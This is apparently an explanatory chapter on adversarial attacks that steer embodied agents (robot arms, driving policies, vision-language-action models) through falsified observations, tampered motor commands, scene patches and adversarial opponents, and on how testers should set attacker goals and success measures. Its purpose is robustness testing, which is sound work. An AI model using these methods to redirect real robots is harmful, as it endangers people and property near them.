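# Adversarial control of embodied agents' behaviour, and how to test robustness to it

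## What embodied agents are and how their behaviour can be steered

An embodied agent is a system that senses an environment and acts in it through a physical or simulated body. Examples include robot arms, self-driving cars, and jointed figures trained to run inside a physics simulator. In many of these agents, a neural network takes in sensor readings, sometimes together with a written instruction, and outputs the next movement. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the agent's policy.

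Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network that classifies images give the wrong label, even when a person would notice no difference. A policy built on the same kind of network has the same weakness, but its mistakes cause a robot to move wrongly. An adversary who controls part of what the robot senses may therefore be able to make it fail. A more ambitious adversary tries to make the robot (the victim) carry out a particular behaviour (the target behaviour). This is a behaviour-targeted attack, and it succeeds only when the victim shows the target behaviour.

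If a robot arm has been trained to close a sliding window, an adversary can easily keep it from doing so, since almost any disturbance that spoils the movement will work. Making the arm slide a half-closed window fully open is much harder, because it requires a particular sequence of movements from an arm that was never trained to open windows.

### The agents and their test environments

The arm in this example runs a single-task reinforcement-learning policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked simulated arms of this kind, each trained for a million time steps on one job: opening a window, closing a window, locking a door, or turning a tap. The input to such a policy can be as simple as a list of coordinates for the hand and the handle.

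A Decision Transformer is a sequence model, similar to the networks behind chatbots, that learns from logged runs instead of its own trial and error. The logs record what the agent observed, what it did and how much reward was still to come. At run time, the operator specifies a high reward and the model continues the sequence with the next action. Because recent observations stay in its input, a false one can keep influencing its actions for several steps after the adversary has stopped.

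Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Their developers usually start from a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further on robot demonstrations. The same VLA may be able to open a window, close it or put a cup in the sink, depending on the instruction it receives.

Most tests of these agents happen in simulation, and four names recur:

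- Meta-World contains 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated arm, among them opening and closing windows, drawers and doors.
- MuJoCo is a physics simulator, whose best-known test tasks are jointed bodies such as a "cheetah" and a "walker" that have to move forward.
- LIBERO contains 130 household-style manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction, in suites that vary the layout, the objects or the goal.
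- SimplerEnv contains simulated copies of real robot test set-ups, built so that scores in simulation track scores on the hardware.

### The decision process, with and without an adversary

The standard description of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in; for the window arm, a state records where the hand is and how far the window has slid. A is the set of actions, here small movements of the hand. The reward function R gives a number for each step, higher when the window moves towards its frame. The transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance that the world goes from state s to s′ if the agent takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

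A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. Training searches for a policy with high value.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to the MDP and called the result a state-adversarial MDP. The adversary is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s). The victim draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true state, according to p(s′|s, a). They give the example of a car that hits a wall because its satellite positioning is slightly off and it follows a route that would be safe from its estimated position.

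Without some limit the adversary could report anything at all and the problem would be trivial. So Zhang and colleagues give each state a set B(s) of permitted false states. The usual choice is every state within a distance ε of the true one, where ε is the attack budget:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖ ≤ ε }

Attackers often measure the distance by the largest change to any single number. With ε = 2 cm, the adversary may misreport all the coordinates of the arm's hand at once, each by up to 2 cm.

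Unlike tampering with the world, an observation perturbation changes neither p nor s. Making the window heavier changes p, and holding it shut with a second arm changes s. An observation perturbation also differs from ordinary sensor noise, which follows some fixed distribution, because the adversary can pick the worst permitted error at every moment.

Victim and adversary together form a composite policy:

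(π∘ν)(a|s) = π(a|ν(s))

Once π and ν are fixed, together they act as one policy on true states in an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues use this in their first proof to show that the standard equation for the value of a policy still holds.

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In the composite policy, the adversary steers the victim by choosing, in each true state s, among the actions the victim would take in the false states in B(s). A bigger budget usually gives the adversary more actions to choose from. The adversary can make the window arm open the window, even if nobody trained it to, as long as at least one available action in every state along the way helps to open it.

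Bai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed victim, choosing the best false states to show it is itself an MDP. The adversary's actions in this MDP are the false states, and the transitions include the victim's response. Any reinforcement-learning method can therefore train an adversary, given a reward for the target behaviour. In the state-adversarial MDP as Zhang and colleagues define it, the adversary only minimises the victim's reward. This is the wrong objective for a behaviour-targeted attack, because a victim can earn little reward in many ways, and most of them don't involve the target behaviour, such as opening a window.

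Zhang and colleagues construct a world of three states in which the policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing once an adversary makes the agent mistake one state for another. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state against the strongest adversary, because protecting one state can lower the value of another.

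The value a policy loses to the strongest adversary is at most a constant α times the largest difference between its action probabilities at a true state and at a false state the adversary is permitted to show it. The difference is measured in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is an argument for policy smoothing, which means training a policy so that small changes in its observation change its actions little. But the guarantee is weak. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, α is roughly 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, no policy can earn a total discounted reward of more than 100 times the largest reward, so the bound exceeds any possible loss once the total variation is above about 0.005.

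### Three time steps at the window

An embodied agent works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state and therefore what the agent observes next. When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, by contrast, the error does not affect the next photograph it receives.

Suppose the arm's hand starts in the air on the closed side of the window's handle. To close the window it has to cross over the handle to the open side, lower itself and push back towards the frame. The adversary may misreport each coordinate by 2 cm. (The numbers are made up, to keep the example small.)

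| Step | True state | State the victim receives | Victim's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hand in the air, 1 cm short of the handle | Hand in the air, 1 cm past the handle | Lowers the hand |
| 1 | Hand down, 1 cm short of the handle | Hand still 2 cm up, 1 cm short of the handle | Moves towards the open side |
| 2 | Hand pressing on the wrong face of the handle, window further open than before | The truth | Depends on whether training covered such a state |

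Both actions are correct for the state that the victim received. Lowering the hand is right once it has passed the handle, and moving across is right while the hand is still in the air. The two movements open the window when the victim carries them out in the true states.

The action a₀ helps determine the state s₁, which limits the false states the adversary can present next. The victim responds to one of these with a₁, which helps determine s₂. A wrong first action therefore affects everything that follows. Without the false report at step 0, the arm would cross the handle as it should. The hand would then be above or beyond the handle at step 1, where the false height would do little harm.

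By step 2 the adversary could stop interfering. The victim would then observe its situation accurately, but that situation never occurs in successful runs of window-closing, so there is no reason to expect a policy trained only on such runs to handle it well. The loop can also help the victim, because a policy that has learned to recover from mistakes may lift the hand and start again, and the adversary then has to respond.

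### Early attacks, 2017 to 2020

Most of the first attacks targeted small networks playing Atari video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested policies trained with three algorithms on four games, altering the screen image before it reached the policy. Their method shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that most lowers the probability of the action the policy ranks highest. With white-box access, where the adversary sees the policy's parameters, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 in many cases cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered the score, but by less. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so it would be lost if the picture were saved as an ordinary image file. The adversary in these tests wrote values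 directly into the network's input, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an "enchanting attack" that steers a game-playing agent to a state of the adversary's choosing, whereas Huang and colleagues aimed to make the agent lose. A network predicts future screens for a given series of actions, and a planner searches for a series that ends near the chosen state. The adversary perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first planned action. The adversary then plans again from the state the game actually reaches, because any one perturbation can fail and make the original plan worthless. Lin and colleagues report success in more than 70% of attempts. They also showed that attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another did as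 much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter of the interventions.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, tried to make the victim follow a whole policy of the adversary's choosing, rather than just reach a chosen state. For each action in the game, they computed in advance one faint mask that makes the victim take that action when laid over almost any screen. During play, the adversary applies the mask for the action the target policy would take. An Atari agent's input is a stack of the last four screens. Earlier attacks altered the whole stack, which amounts to editing the agent's memory, but Hussenot and colleagues restricted the adversary to altering the newest screen.

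One experiment tested whether the victim had adopted the target's behaviour by using a weaker player as the victim and a stronger player as the target, then checking whether the victim's score rose to the target's level. With the best masks, the victim took the intended action more than 99% of the time and the scores matched. At 85%, they did not. This is less surprising over a sequence of actions. If misses were independent, a victim with an 85% rate would take ten intended actions in a row only about 20% of the time, compared with 90% for a victim with a 99% rate. An attack can therefore have a high success rate per action without ever producing the target behaviour. The score is also an imperfect check, since two quite different ways of playing can earn the same points.

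*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks on agents that were embodied in a fuller sense, moving through simulated houses and answering questions such as which room the chessboard was in. The adversary changed the surface textures of objects in the house, such as a sofa or a laptop. Accuracy fell from 50% to 6% for agents starting 10 steps from the object they were asked about, and from 40% to 3% for those starting 50 steps away. In a separate test, the altered textures made agents stop early, so those starting 50 steps away made almost no progress towards the object. The textures also worked in a second, more realistic renderer, though less well. Liu and colleagues left tests in real rooms to future work.

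Repainting a sofa fits the state-adversarial MDP only loosely. The adversary chooses the texture once, and the camera's position and the light then determine how it appears in each image. An adversary inside the data stream can choose a new false state at every step and correct its own failures, as Lin and colleagues did. The sofa's texture has to work from every angle without correction. This is a large handicap, but repainting needs no access to the agent's software while it runs.

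Changing what the agent observes has since become one of the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Bai and colleagues learn the target behaviour from comparisons between examples, so they don't need a finished target policy. Other researchers have turned to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which an adversary can manipulate through the camera or the instruction.

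### Are more capable agents easier to steer?

A VLA differs from the window arm in how much it can do, and it is unclear which way that cuts.

Each skill that developers add to an agent may give an adversary one more behaviour to trigger. The window arm has no window-opening skill, so an adversary has to know how to open a window and assemble the behaviour step by step from stray movements. Hussenot and colleagues showed how far this can go when they attacked a network with random weights, which could not play at all, and made it follow the strong player's policy. All the skill came from the adversary. With a VLA that already opens windows on request, the adversary might need only one well-chosen input that has the same effect as the sentence "open the window". The robot would then use its own skill to complete the task and recover from slips.

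A capable agent also uses more of its surroundings, and an adversary can alter anything it uses. Liu and colleagues found that when agents were asked where an object was, changing the furniture around it misled them more than changing the object alone, because they had been using the furniture as a clue.

A more general agent might instead be harder to steer, because it may understand its situation better. An agent trained on many scenes and tasks has met more odd states and may know how to get out of them. If it receives several camera views, an instruction and a record of its own recent movements, false data in one channel may conflict with the others. At step 1 of the window example, an agent that took account of having just lowered its hand could discount a report that the hand was still in the air. Some old evidence supports this view. In the same random-weights experiment, a simple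 attack that never made the trained player reproduce the target behaviour worked well on the untrained one. Lin and colleagues also cite a finding from image recognition that more accurate classifiers tend to be more robust. However, the difference between a random network and a trained Atari player is very unlike the difference between a window arm and a VLA, so the experiment's result may not carry over.

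Comparisons between agents are also easy to get wrong, because a perturbation computed against one agent may barely affect another that is still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports tests on simulated arms that learned from demonstrations. On a task called Square, a perturbation computed against a plain imitation policy cut that policy's success rate to 7% but left a diffusion policy, a newer design, at 93%. A perturbation computed against the diffusion policy itself cut its success rate to 12%.

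## Choosing the attacker's goal, access and means of influence

An attack can stop a robot from doing its job without achieving the adversary's goal. Before building any attack, a tester therefore has to write down what the adversary wants, what they know about the agent and what they can change.

### Five goals

Published attacks pursue five kinds of goal:

- Lower reward: the victim does badly at its own task, no matter how. Huang and colleagues had this goal in their Atari attacks. So does the adversary in *BadWAM* (2026), who wants a robot to fail the task in its instruction.
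- A chosen end state: the victim ends up in a particular situation, by any route, as in the enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues.
- A prescribed action or path: the victim outputs particular movements, whatever comes of them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) the target is a fixed sequence of robot actions.
- A whole target behaviour: in every state it meets, the victim acts as a policy of the adversary's choosing would. Hussenot and colleagues tried this with their masks.
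- Completion of another task: the robot finishes a job the adversary picked while its user's instruction asks for a different one. This is task redirection.

An attack with any goal other than lowering reward is behaviour-targeted, because making the robot fail is not enough to achieve that goal. An attack can also achieve one of these goals without achieving another. For example, a robot may output every movement on the adversary's list and still not pick up the cup, because the cup was two centimetres to the left of where the adversary had assumed. A robot that had taken on the adversary's task would look, adjust and pick it up.

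Some attacks have a more specific goal than lowering reward but don't give the robot a new task. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patterned square, 25 cm across, that the adversary lays under whichever object they want the robot to mishandle. They point out that a high rate of task failure doesn't show that the adversary chose which object the robot mishandled. A tester also has to check that the robot still handles the other objects properly.

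Every attacker goal needs a success condition that someone can check in the logs. "Make the car visit the shop" is too vague, so the condition could be that the car comes within 50 metres of the shop on a trip whose normal route stays a kilometre away.

### Why lost reward is a poor measure

Bai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that collects coins in a place where there is also a bomb. An adversary who minimises the robot's reward only has to keep it away from the coins, so the robot may wander about harmlessly and score zero. An adversary who wants the robot to run into the bomb has to steer it there. If the reward counts only coins, the robot scores zero in that case too.

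In the coin example, reward falls whether or not the adversary gets what they want. An adversary can also get what they want while reward barely falls. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) describes a self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and safely and receives a large penalty for an accident. An adversary who minimises reward tries to cause an accident somewhere along the route. Another might make the car slow down at a certain crossing to create a traffic jam, or steer it past a shop that profits from the visit. A car that passes the shop and arrives three minutes late has lost almost no reward, so a tester who watches only the reward would record a failed attack.

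Two adversaries who both want a crash may want different kinds of crash. In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues contrast an adversary who wants any accident with one who wants the car to hit a specific vehicle from the side, on a set route and at a set time.

A tester also cannot get the adversary's goal by reversing the sign of the victim's reward. Yamabe and colleagues note that in Meta-World the reward for opening a window is not the negative of the reward for closing it. Bai and colleagues also point out that, in practice, an outsider rarely knows the reward the developers used in training.

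Reward minimisation is still useful when failure itself is the harm. If every stoppage on a factory line costs money, for example, the tester doesn't need to guess what an adversary might want. It also works when the reward already penalises the harm that worries the tester, as the car's reward does with its crash penalty.

Here is an invented example. Two kitchen robots, A and B, have the instruction to put a cup in the sink. The adversary wants the cup in the bin. Each robot does 20 trials under attack:

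| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink | 8 | 8 |
| Cup dropped, or robot stopped | 12 | 1 |
| Cup in the bin | 0 | 11 |

Robots A and B both fail in 60% of trials, but the adversary never gets what they want from A and gets it from B more than half the time. In a test that measures only the failure rate, the two would look equally robust.

### What the adversary knows

An adversary without white-box access may still have black-box access, where they see the policy's inputs and the actions it outputs, or no-box access, where they see only the inputs.

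White-box access fits an insider, someone who has stolen the model's weights, or anyone at all if the developer has published them, as many research groups do with their VLAs. Black-box access fits a competitor or customer who owns a copy of the robot, or anyone who can send queries to a server that runs the policy. No-box access fits someone who can read the sensor data but has no record of the commands the policy sends to the motors.

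An adversary may also have full access to a different model and hope that the attack carries over to the target. Liu, Lin and colleagues computed their patch on FastWAM, a world-action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change), and tried it on other models without using their parameters or feedback. On one of these, LaWAM, the patch cut average success over four LIBERO suites from 99% to about 42%, while a square of random colours cut it only to 92%. But on FastWAM itself, random colours cut success from 95.5% to about 62%, so much of the damage there came from putting a large, odd-looking square on the table. Without the random square as a control, a tester would attribute all of that damage to the optimised pattern.

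A test report should state both what the attacker knows about the policy and how they can interfere with it, because an attacker can have much of one and little of the other. The no-box adversary of Yamabe and colleagues never sees an action but can falsify all of the victim's sensor readings at every time step. A passer-by who has downloaded the robot's weights knows far more, but may only be able to put something on the floor.

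The threat model should also state how much training the adversary had. Attacks that learn by trial and error can take millions of steps. At ten actions a second, 20 million steps would take 23 days without a break, and most robot owners would notice. So black-box learning usually requires a simulator or a private copy of the victim.

### What the adversary can change

An adversary can falsify the sensed state, such as the coordinates of a robot arm's hand, only by altering the data between the sensor and the policy or by deceiving the sensor itself. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) gives the example of an air traffic control radar, where an attacker would have to tamper with the equipment or break into the communication system. For a robot, the realistic attackers are maintenance staff, suppliers and intruders on its network. Satellite positioning is more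 exposed, because someone nearby with a transmitter can send false signals.

Altering the camera image digitally requires similar access. The adversary in *BadWAM* intercepts the current image, queries the model and passes on a changed image. This is most plausible when a robot sends its images to a remote server. An intruder with this access could probably do more harm by simpler means, so these results are better evidence of the policy's weaknesses than of likely attacks. They also don't set a strict upper limit on the effect of physical attacks, since a poster can change the pixels it covers far more than a small ε would permit.

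Many more people can place or alter objects in the scene. A visitor can leave a patterned mat on a table, and a sender can put a sticker on a parcel. But the attacker has less control, as with the repainted sofa, and people can see the object.

An attacker can influence the robot even more easily with words, if they can speak or type to it or if their text ends up in its instruction. It is difficult to decide what counts as an attack here, because someone who has the right to give the robot orders can simply ask for what they want. The tester therefore has to specify whose instruction is legitimate.

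An adversary who contributes training data, or publishes weights that others build on, can plant a backdoor before the robot is deployed. Backdoors need a separate check. The two other means of influence, the action signal and the behaviour of another agent, have their own literature.

### Tampering with the action signal

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) altered the victim's commands on their way to the motors and left its sensor inputs unchanged. A compromised motor controller could do this, as could an intruder on the network between the controller and the robot's computer. Lee and colleagues also assume that the adversary has a working copy of the victim, or a close substitute, to practise on.

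The victims were two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car, that drive to a randomly placed goal. The adversary picks a second location. At each step the victim chooses an action aₜ from the true state, the adversary adds δₜ, and the environment executes aₜ + δₜ. A second reinforcement-learning policy chooses δₜ. It is rewarded for each reduction in the victim's distance to the adversary's location and penalised whenever the victim is at its own goal. It does not need access to the victim's parameters.

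This is harder than falsifying observations, because the victim's observations are still accurate, so at the next step it detects that it is off course and tries to correct its course.

The attack still worked well on Point. In 1,000-step episodes, with a new pair of goals after each arrival, the victim reached the adversary's location 11.1 times on average and its own goal 0.8 times. Car reached the adversary's location 5.5 times on average and its own goal 4.7 times. The spread between runs was as large as these averages, so control over Car was unreliable at best.

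These figures come from an adversary who saw only the victim's actions and its distance to the adversary's target location. When the adversary also saw the victim's sensor readings, the attack was less effective, with 6.2 arrivals for Point and 1.5 for Car. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actions already carried enough information and the sensor readings acted as noise during training. An adversary may therefore need to observe fewer signals than expected, but still has to know how far the robot is from the target location.

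Victims that often commanded the largest possible movement in either direction resisted attack better, and this held across differently trained copies of Car. However, constant full-power commands wear out real machinery. Further training under attack also helped, reducing arrivals at the adversary's location from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode, but it also reduced arrivals at the victim's own goal from 11.5 to 9.4 when there was no attack.

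This kind of test measures a policy's robustness only if the adversary's perturbation δₜ is limited to well below the full range of the motors. Without a limit, the adversary can cancel the policy's command and replace it with their own, so any policy would fail.

The policies attacked in 2020 were small networks that received a new observation after every action. Many current VLAs output a chunk of several actions and execute some or all of it before the next observation, which delays any correction. If a robot executed a chunk of 32 movements and each was off by 1 mm in the same direction, it would be 32 mm off course before its next observation. *ActFovea* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites SilentDrift, a later attack in which smooth deviations add up inside a chunk in this way. It also cites FreezeVLA, a simple case of prescribing the robot's action, in which false observations make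 the robot stop moving.

### Opponents that upset a trained agent

A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only through physical actions, so they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an adversary could disrupt a trained agent merely by how they move in front of it.

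Gleave and colleagues used two-player games between simulated robots in MuJoCo. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues held a victim fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, with black-box access to the victim and a reward for winning.

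In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stops the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker does so in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

Blockers that lay limp or moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so strangeness alone does not explain this effect. To rule out physical obstruction, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, ordinary value in place of the blocker's true position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but did worse than before against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games. The adversary therefore exploits the same information that helps the runner in ordinary play.

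Four-legged robots in a sumo game were much harder to disrupt than two-legged ones. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values, because the joint positions of a four-legged adversary take 15 values and those of a two-legged one take 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's success from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, using the cruder method of lying where the runner would trip over it. A tester who reruns only the original attack after a fix would miss this weakness.

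The adversary in these games is meant to lower its opponent's reward. Nobody specified that the runner should fall, or where. A tester could replace the reward for winning with a reward for a particular behaviour, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

These victims are also outdated, as they were small networks that took joint positions as input. Later work has mostly widened the setting. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) studies games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and trains the adversary with the help of a model that imitates the victim. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues consider an adversary with only partial control of the other agent, as when a hijacked agent resists. At each step, the other agent follows the adversary with probability ε_π and otherwise behaves normally. In simulated sumo, their adversaries won as often as earlier ones while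 behaving less conspicuously. They also prove that the victim's loss is at most 2ε_π/(1 − γ)² when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, this bound is as weak as the one Zhang and colleagues proved, and is reassuring only when the adversary has control less than once in 200 steps.

In cooperative settings it is harder to say what a successful attack proves, because a partner can ruin a shared task by doing nothing, which reveals no weakness in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches only among partners whose behaviour would be rational with at least one possible partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, such an adversary cut a fixed policy's reward from 240 to 4.6. Road traffic is also partly cooperative, and any other driver could be the adversary. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using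 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained the surrounding cars to lower a driving agent's reward. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports tests of three driving policies against adversarial traffic. A partly learned policy failed less often, but its failures were more severe, which is another reason to measure more than the number of failures.

A tester can also search for dangerous situations without using an opponent to create them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automatic search for football positions in which a strong agent, TiZero, plays much worse than the best available policy. The search found that TiZero scored own goals and handled the offside rule poorly.

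### One decision problem for several kinds of attack

When attacks through sensors, motors and opponents are each studied with a separate method, it is hard to tell which is the most dangerous. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models several of them in a single MDP. It divides each time step into four moments when information passes between the victim and the world. At these moments the adversary may change, in order, the state of the world, the victim's observation, its action and the reward it receives. Changing the reward does not affect an ordinary policy that has finished learning, but it can affect a Decision Transformer, which takes the reward still to come as an input.

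At each moment the adversary has a set of permitted changes, which plays the part that B(s) plays for false states. To rule out a means of influence, the tester allows only "no change" at that moment. The adversary's goal goes into a reward function g(s, a, r):

- For lower reward, g = −r.
- For a whole target behaviour, g = 1 when the victim's action matches the target policy's action in that state, and 0 otherwise.

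The adversary's MDP has four steps for every step of the victim's, so its discount factor is γ^(1/4), which multiplies up to γ over one of the victim's steps. McMahan and colleagues prove that the best policy in this MDP is the best attack on a fixed victim, and that it can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states, observations, actions and rewards.

In one experiment, the victim has 20 steps to walk from one corner of a 10 × 10 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The adversary tries to minimise the victim's reward, but can interfere only in two unguarded areas near the edges.

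| What the adversary changes | Victim's total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| What the victim observes | −100 |
| The state itself | 0 |
| The victim's actions | −160 |

Physically moving the victim around the grid did the least damage of the three attacks, although it appears to give the attacker the most power. The victim could still see where it was and walked straight out of the lava. Another grid layout could reverse the ranking. The victim failed to reach its goal under all three attacks, so a tester who counted only arrivals would have found no difference between them.

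McMahan and colleagues also computed a defence: a route that passes between the two unguarded areas and still earns 3. This defence depends on knowing where the adversary can attack. In general, finding even a nearly optimal defence is computationally intractable when the adversary can falsify observations.

The guarantee about computing attacks doesn't help in practice for a robot with a camera. The computation is polynomial in the number of possible observations, and even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values. For such agents, a tester has to train an adversary and can't be sure it is the strongest one. The framework is still useful because it requires the tester to specify the goal as a reward and list the permitted changes for each means of influence. Yamabe and colleagues have since proved a related result for observation attacks that try to make the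 agent follow a target policy, and used it to train adversaries from demonstrations.

### A grid for planning the test

In the grid below, the tester crosses out any row that no plausible adversary could use against the robot and any column whose goal would harm nobody. In each remaining cell, the tester records the assumed access, the limit on the adversary's changes, the success condition, and how many trials met that condition with and without the attack. For the adversary in *BadWAM*, the entry under "Lower reward" would begin "black-box, sees output actions only; may replace the camera image; succeeds if the robot fails its task". The names in the grid are published attacks that a tester could start from. An empty cell means only that none of the attacks described so far fits there.

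| Means of influence | Lower reward | Chosen end state | Prescribed action or path | Whole target behaviour | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed state | Zhang and colleagues | | | Bai and colleagues; Yamabe and colleagues | |
| Camera image | Huang and colleagues; *BadWAM* | Lin and colleagues | | Hussenot and colleagues | |
| Objects in the scene | Liu, Lin and colleagues (for a chosen object) | | *Hidden in Plain Sight* | | |
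| Words | | | | | |
| Action signal | McMahan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | | | |
| Another agent | Gleave and colleagues | | | | |
| Training data | | | | | |

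## Steering a trained policy towards behaviour that people prefer

An adversary who wants a particular behaviour has to specify it in a form that a training algorithm can use. This is easy for closing a window, because a program can measure how far the window has slid and set the reward accordingly. "Balance on one leg" or "walk as if the left knee hurt" is much harder to turn into a formula, although most people would recognise either in a video. Bai and colleagues designed their attack, RAT, for such goals. Someone compares pairs of short clips and picks the one that looks more like the wanted behaviour, and the attack learns from these choices. The preferences belong to the attacker, or to a tester playing the attacker, so the preferred behaviour may well be harmful.

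The main alternatives to RAT are SA-RL and PA-AD, two attacks that need a written reward. Both are simpler than RAT, and SA-RL does better on some tasks.

### Training an adversary on a written reward

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack now known as SA-RL. The adversary is a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs a change to it. If the changed state lies outside the permitted set B(s), the method moves it back inside. The victim acts on the changed state, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the adversary over many episodes. It treats the victim as part of the environment, so the adversary never needs the victim's parameters.

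Because SA-RL trains the adversary on the sum of rewards over time, the adversary can let the agent take a harmless action to reach a state where it can do more damage. As a result, SA-RL did more damage than the strongest earlier attack on two simulated bodies, Ant and HalfCheetah. The earlier attack made them stop moving, which left them with less than a tenth of their usual reward. SA-RL made them move backwards, and their reward became strongly negative.

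Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent on a small grid, which looked up the best action for each square in a table and used no neural network. The adversary made the agent repeatedly walk into a trap by misreporting its position by one square. A policy that took past observations into account coped with the same adversary.

If the state is an image, SA-RL's adversary has to learn by trial and error how to change every pixel, which soon becomes impractical. PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action probabilities should shift, for example towards "left" and away from "right". In an Atari game, it deals with at most 18 action probabilities instead of thousands of pixels. The actor needs no training, because it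 uses the victim's parameters to compute the permitted false state that pushes the victim furthest in the chosen direction.

Sun and colleagues prove that, in principle, this division does not weaken the attack. They consider the set of all policies that permitted false states can make the victim follow, and show that one of the worst for the victim always lies on the set's outer edge, where the actor has pushed as far as the budget allows. In practice, the method requires white-box access to the victim.

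Both attacks aim to lower the victim's reward. To make either one behaviour-targeted, a tester replaces the negated reward with a reward for the target behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues did this in Meta-World, with victims trained for the opposite of the adversary's task. They let the adversary misreport each number in the state by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the average total reward on the adversary's task over 50 episodes. The "step by step" attack searches in each state for the false state that brings the victim's action closest to that of a policy trained for the adversary's task.

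| Adversary's task | Arm trained for this task | SA-RL | PA-AD | Step by step | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 4,505 | 4,255 | 1,666 | 947 |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 506 | 493 | 515 | 322 |
| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 3,421 | 3,295 | 531 | 391 |
| Lock a door | 3,845 | 1,937 | 763 | 640 | 589 |
| Turn a tap on | 4,544 | 1,448 | 1,420 | 2,541 | 1,372 |

Under the SA-RL attack, an arm trained to open windows closed them almost as well as an arm trained to close them. No attack had much success at making a window-closing arm open windows. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to how much the two policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. A tester who tries only one of the two tasks could therefore conclude that such arms are easy to steer or that they are nearly immune, depending on the task.

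PA-AD had more access than SA-RL but did no better on these five tasks, probably because a state in Meta-World is a short list of numbers, which leaves the director little to simplify. Random noise scored 947 on the window-closing task because Meta-World gives some reward for partial progress, so that score does not mean the window ever closed.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

RAT starts without any reward for the target behaviour. Suppose the victim is an arm trained to open a window and the attacker wants the window closed, which is the reverse of the earlier example and one of the cases Bai and colleagues tested. The attacker looks at two short clips of the arm moving, A and B, and says which is closer to what they want. A neural network called the reward model assigns a number r̂(s, a) to each pair of state s and action a. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's score,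 R_A or R_B.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability that the attacker prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula in 1952 to rank things by paired comparison. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and gets closer to 0% or 100% as the difference grows.

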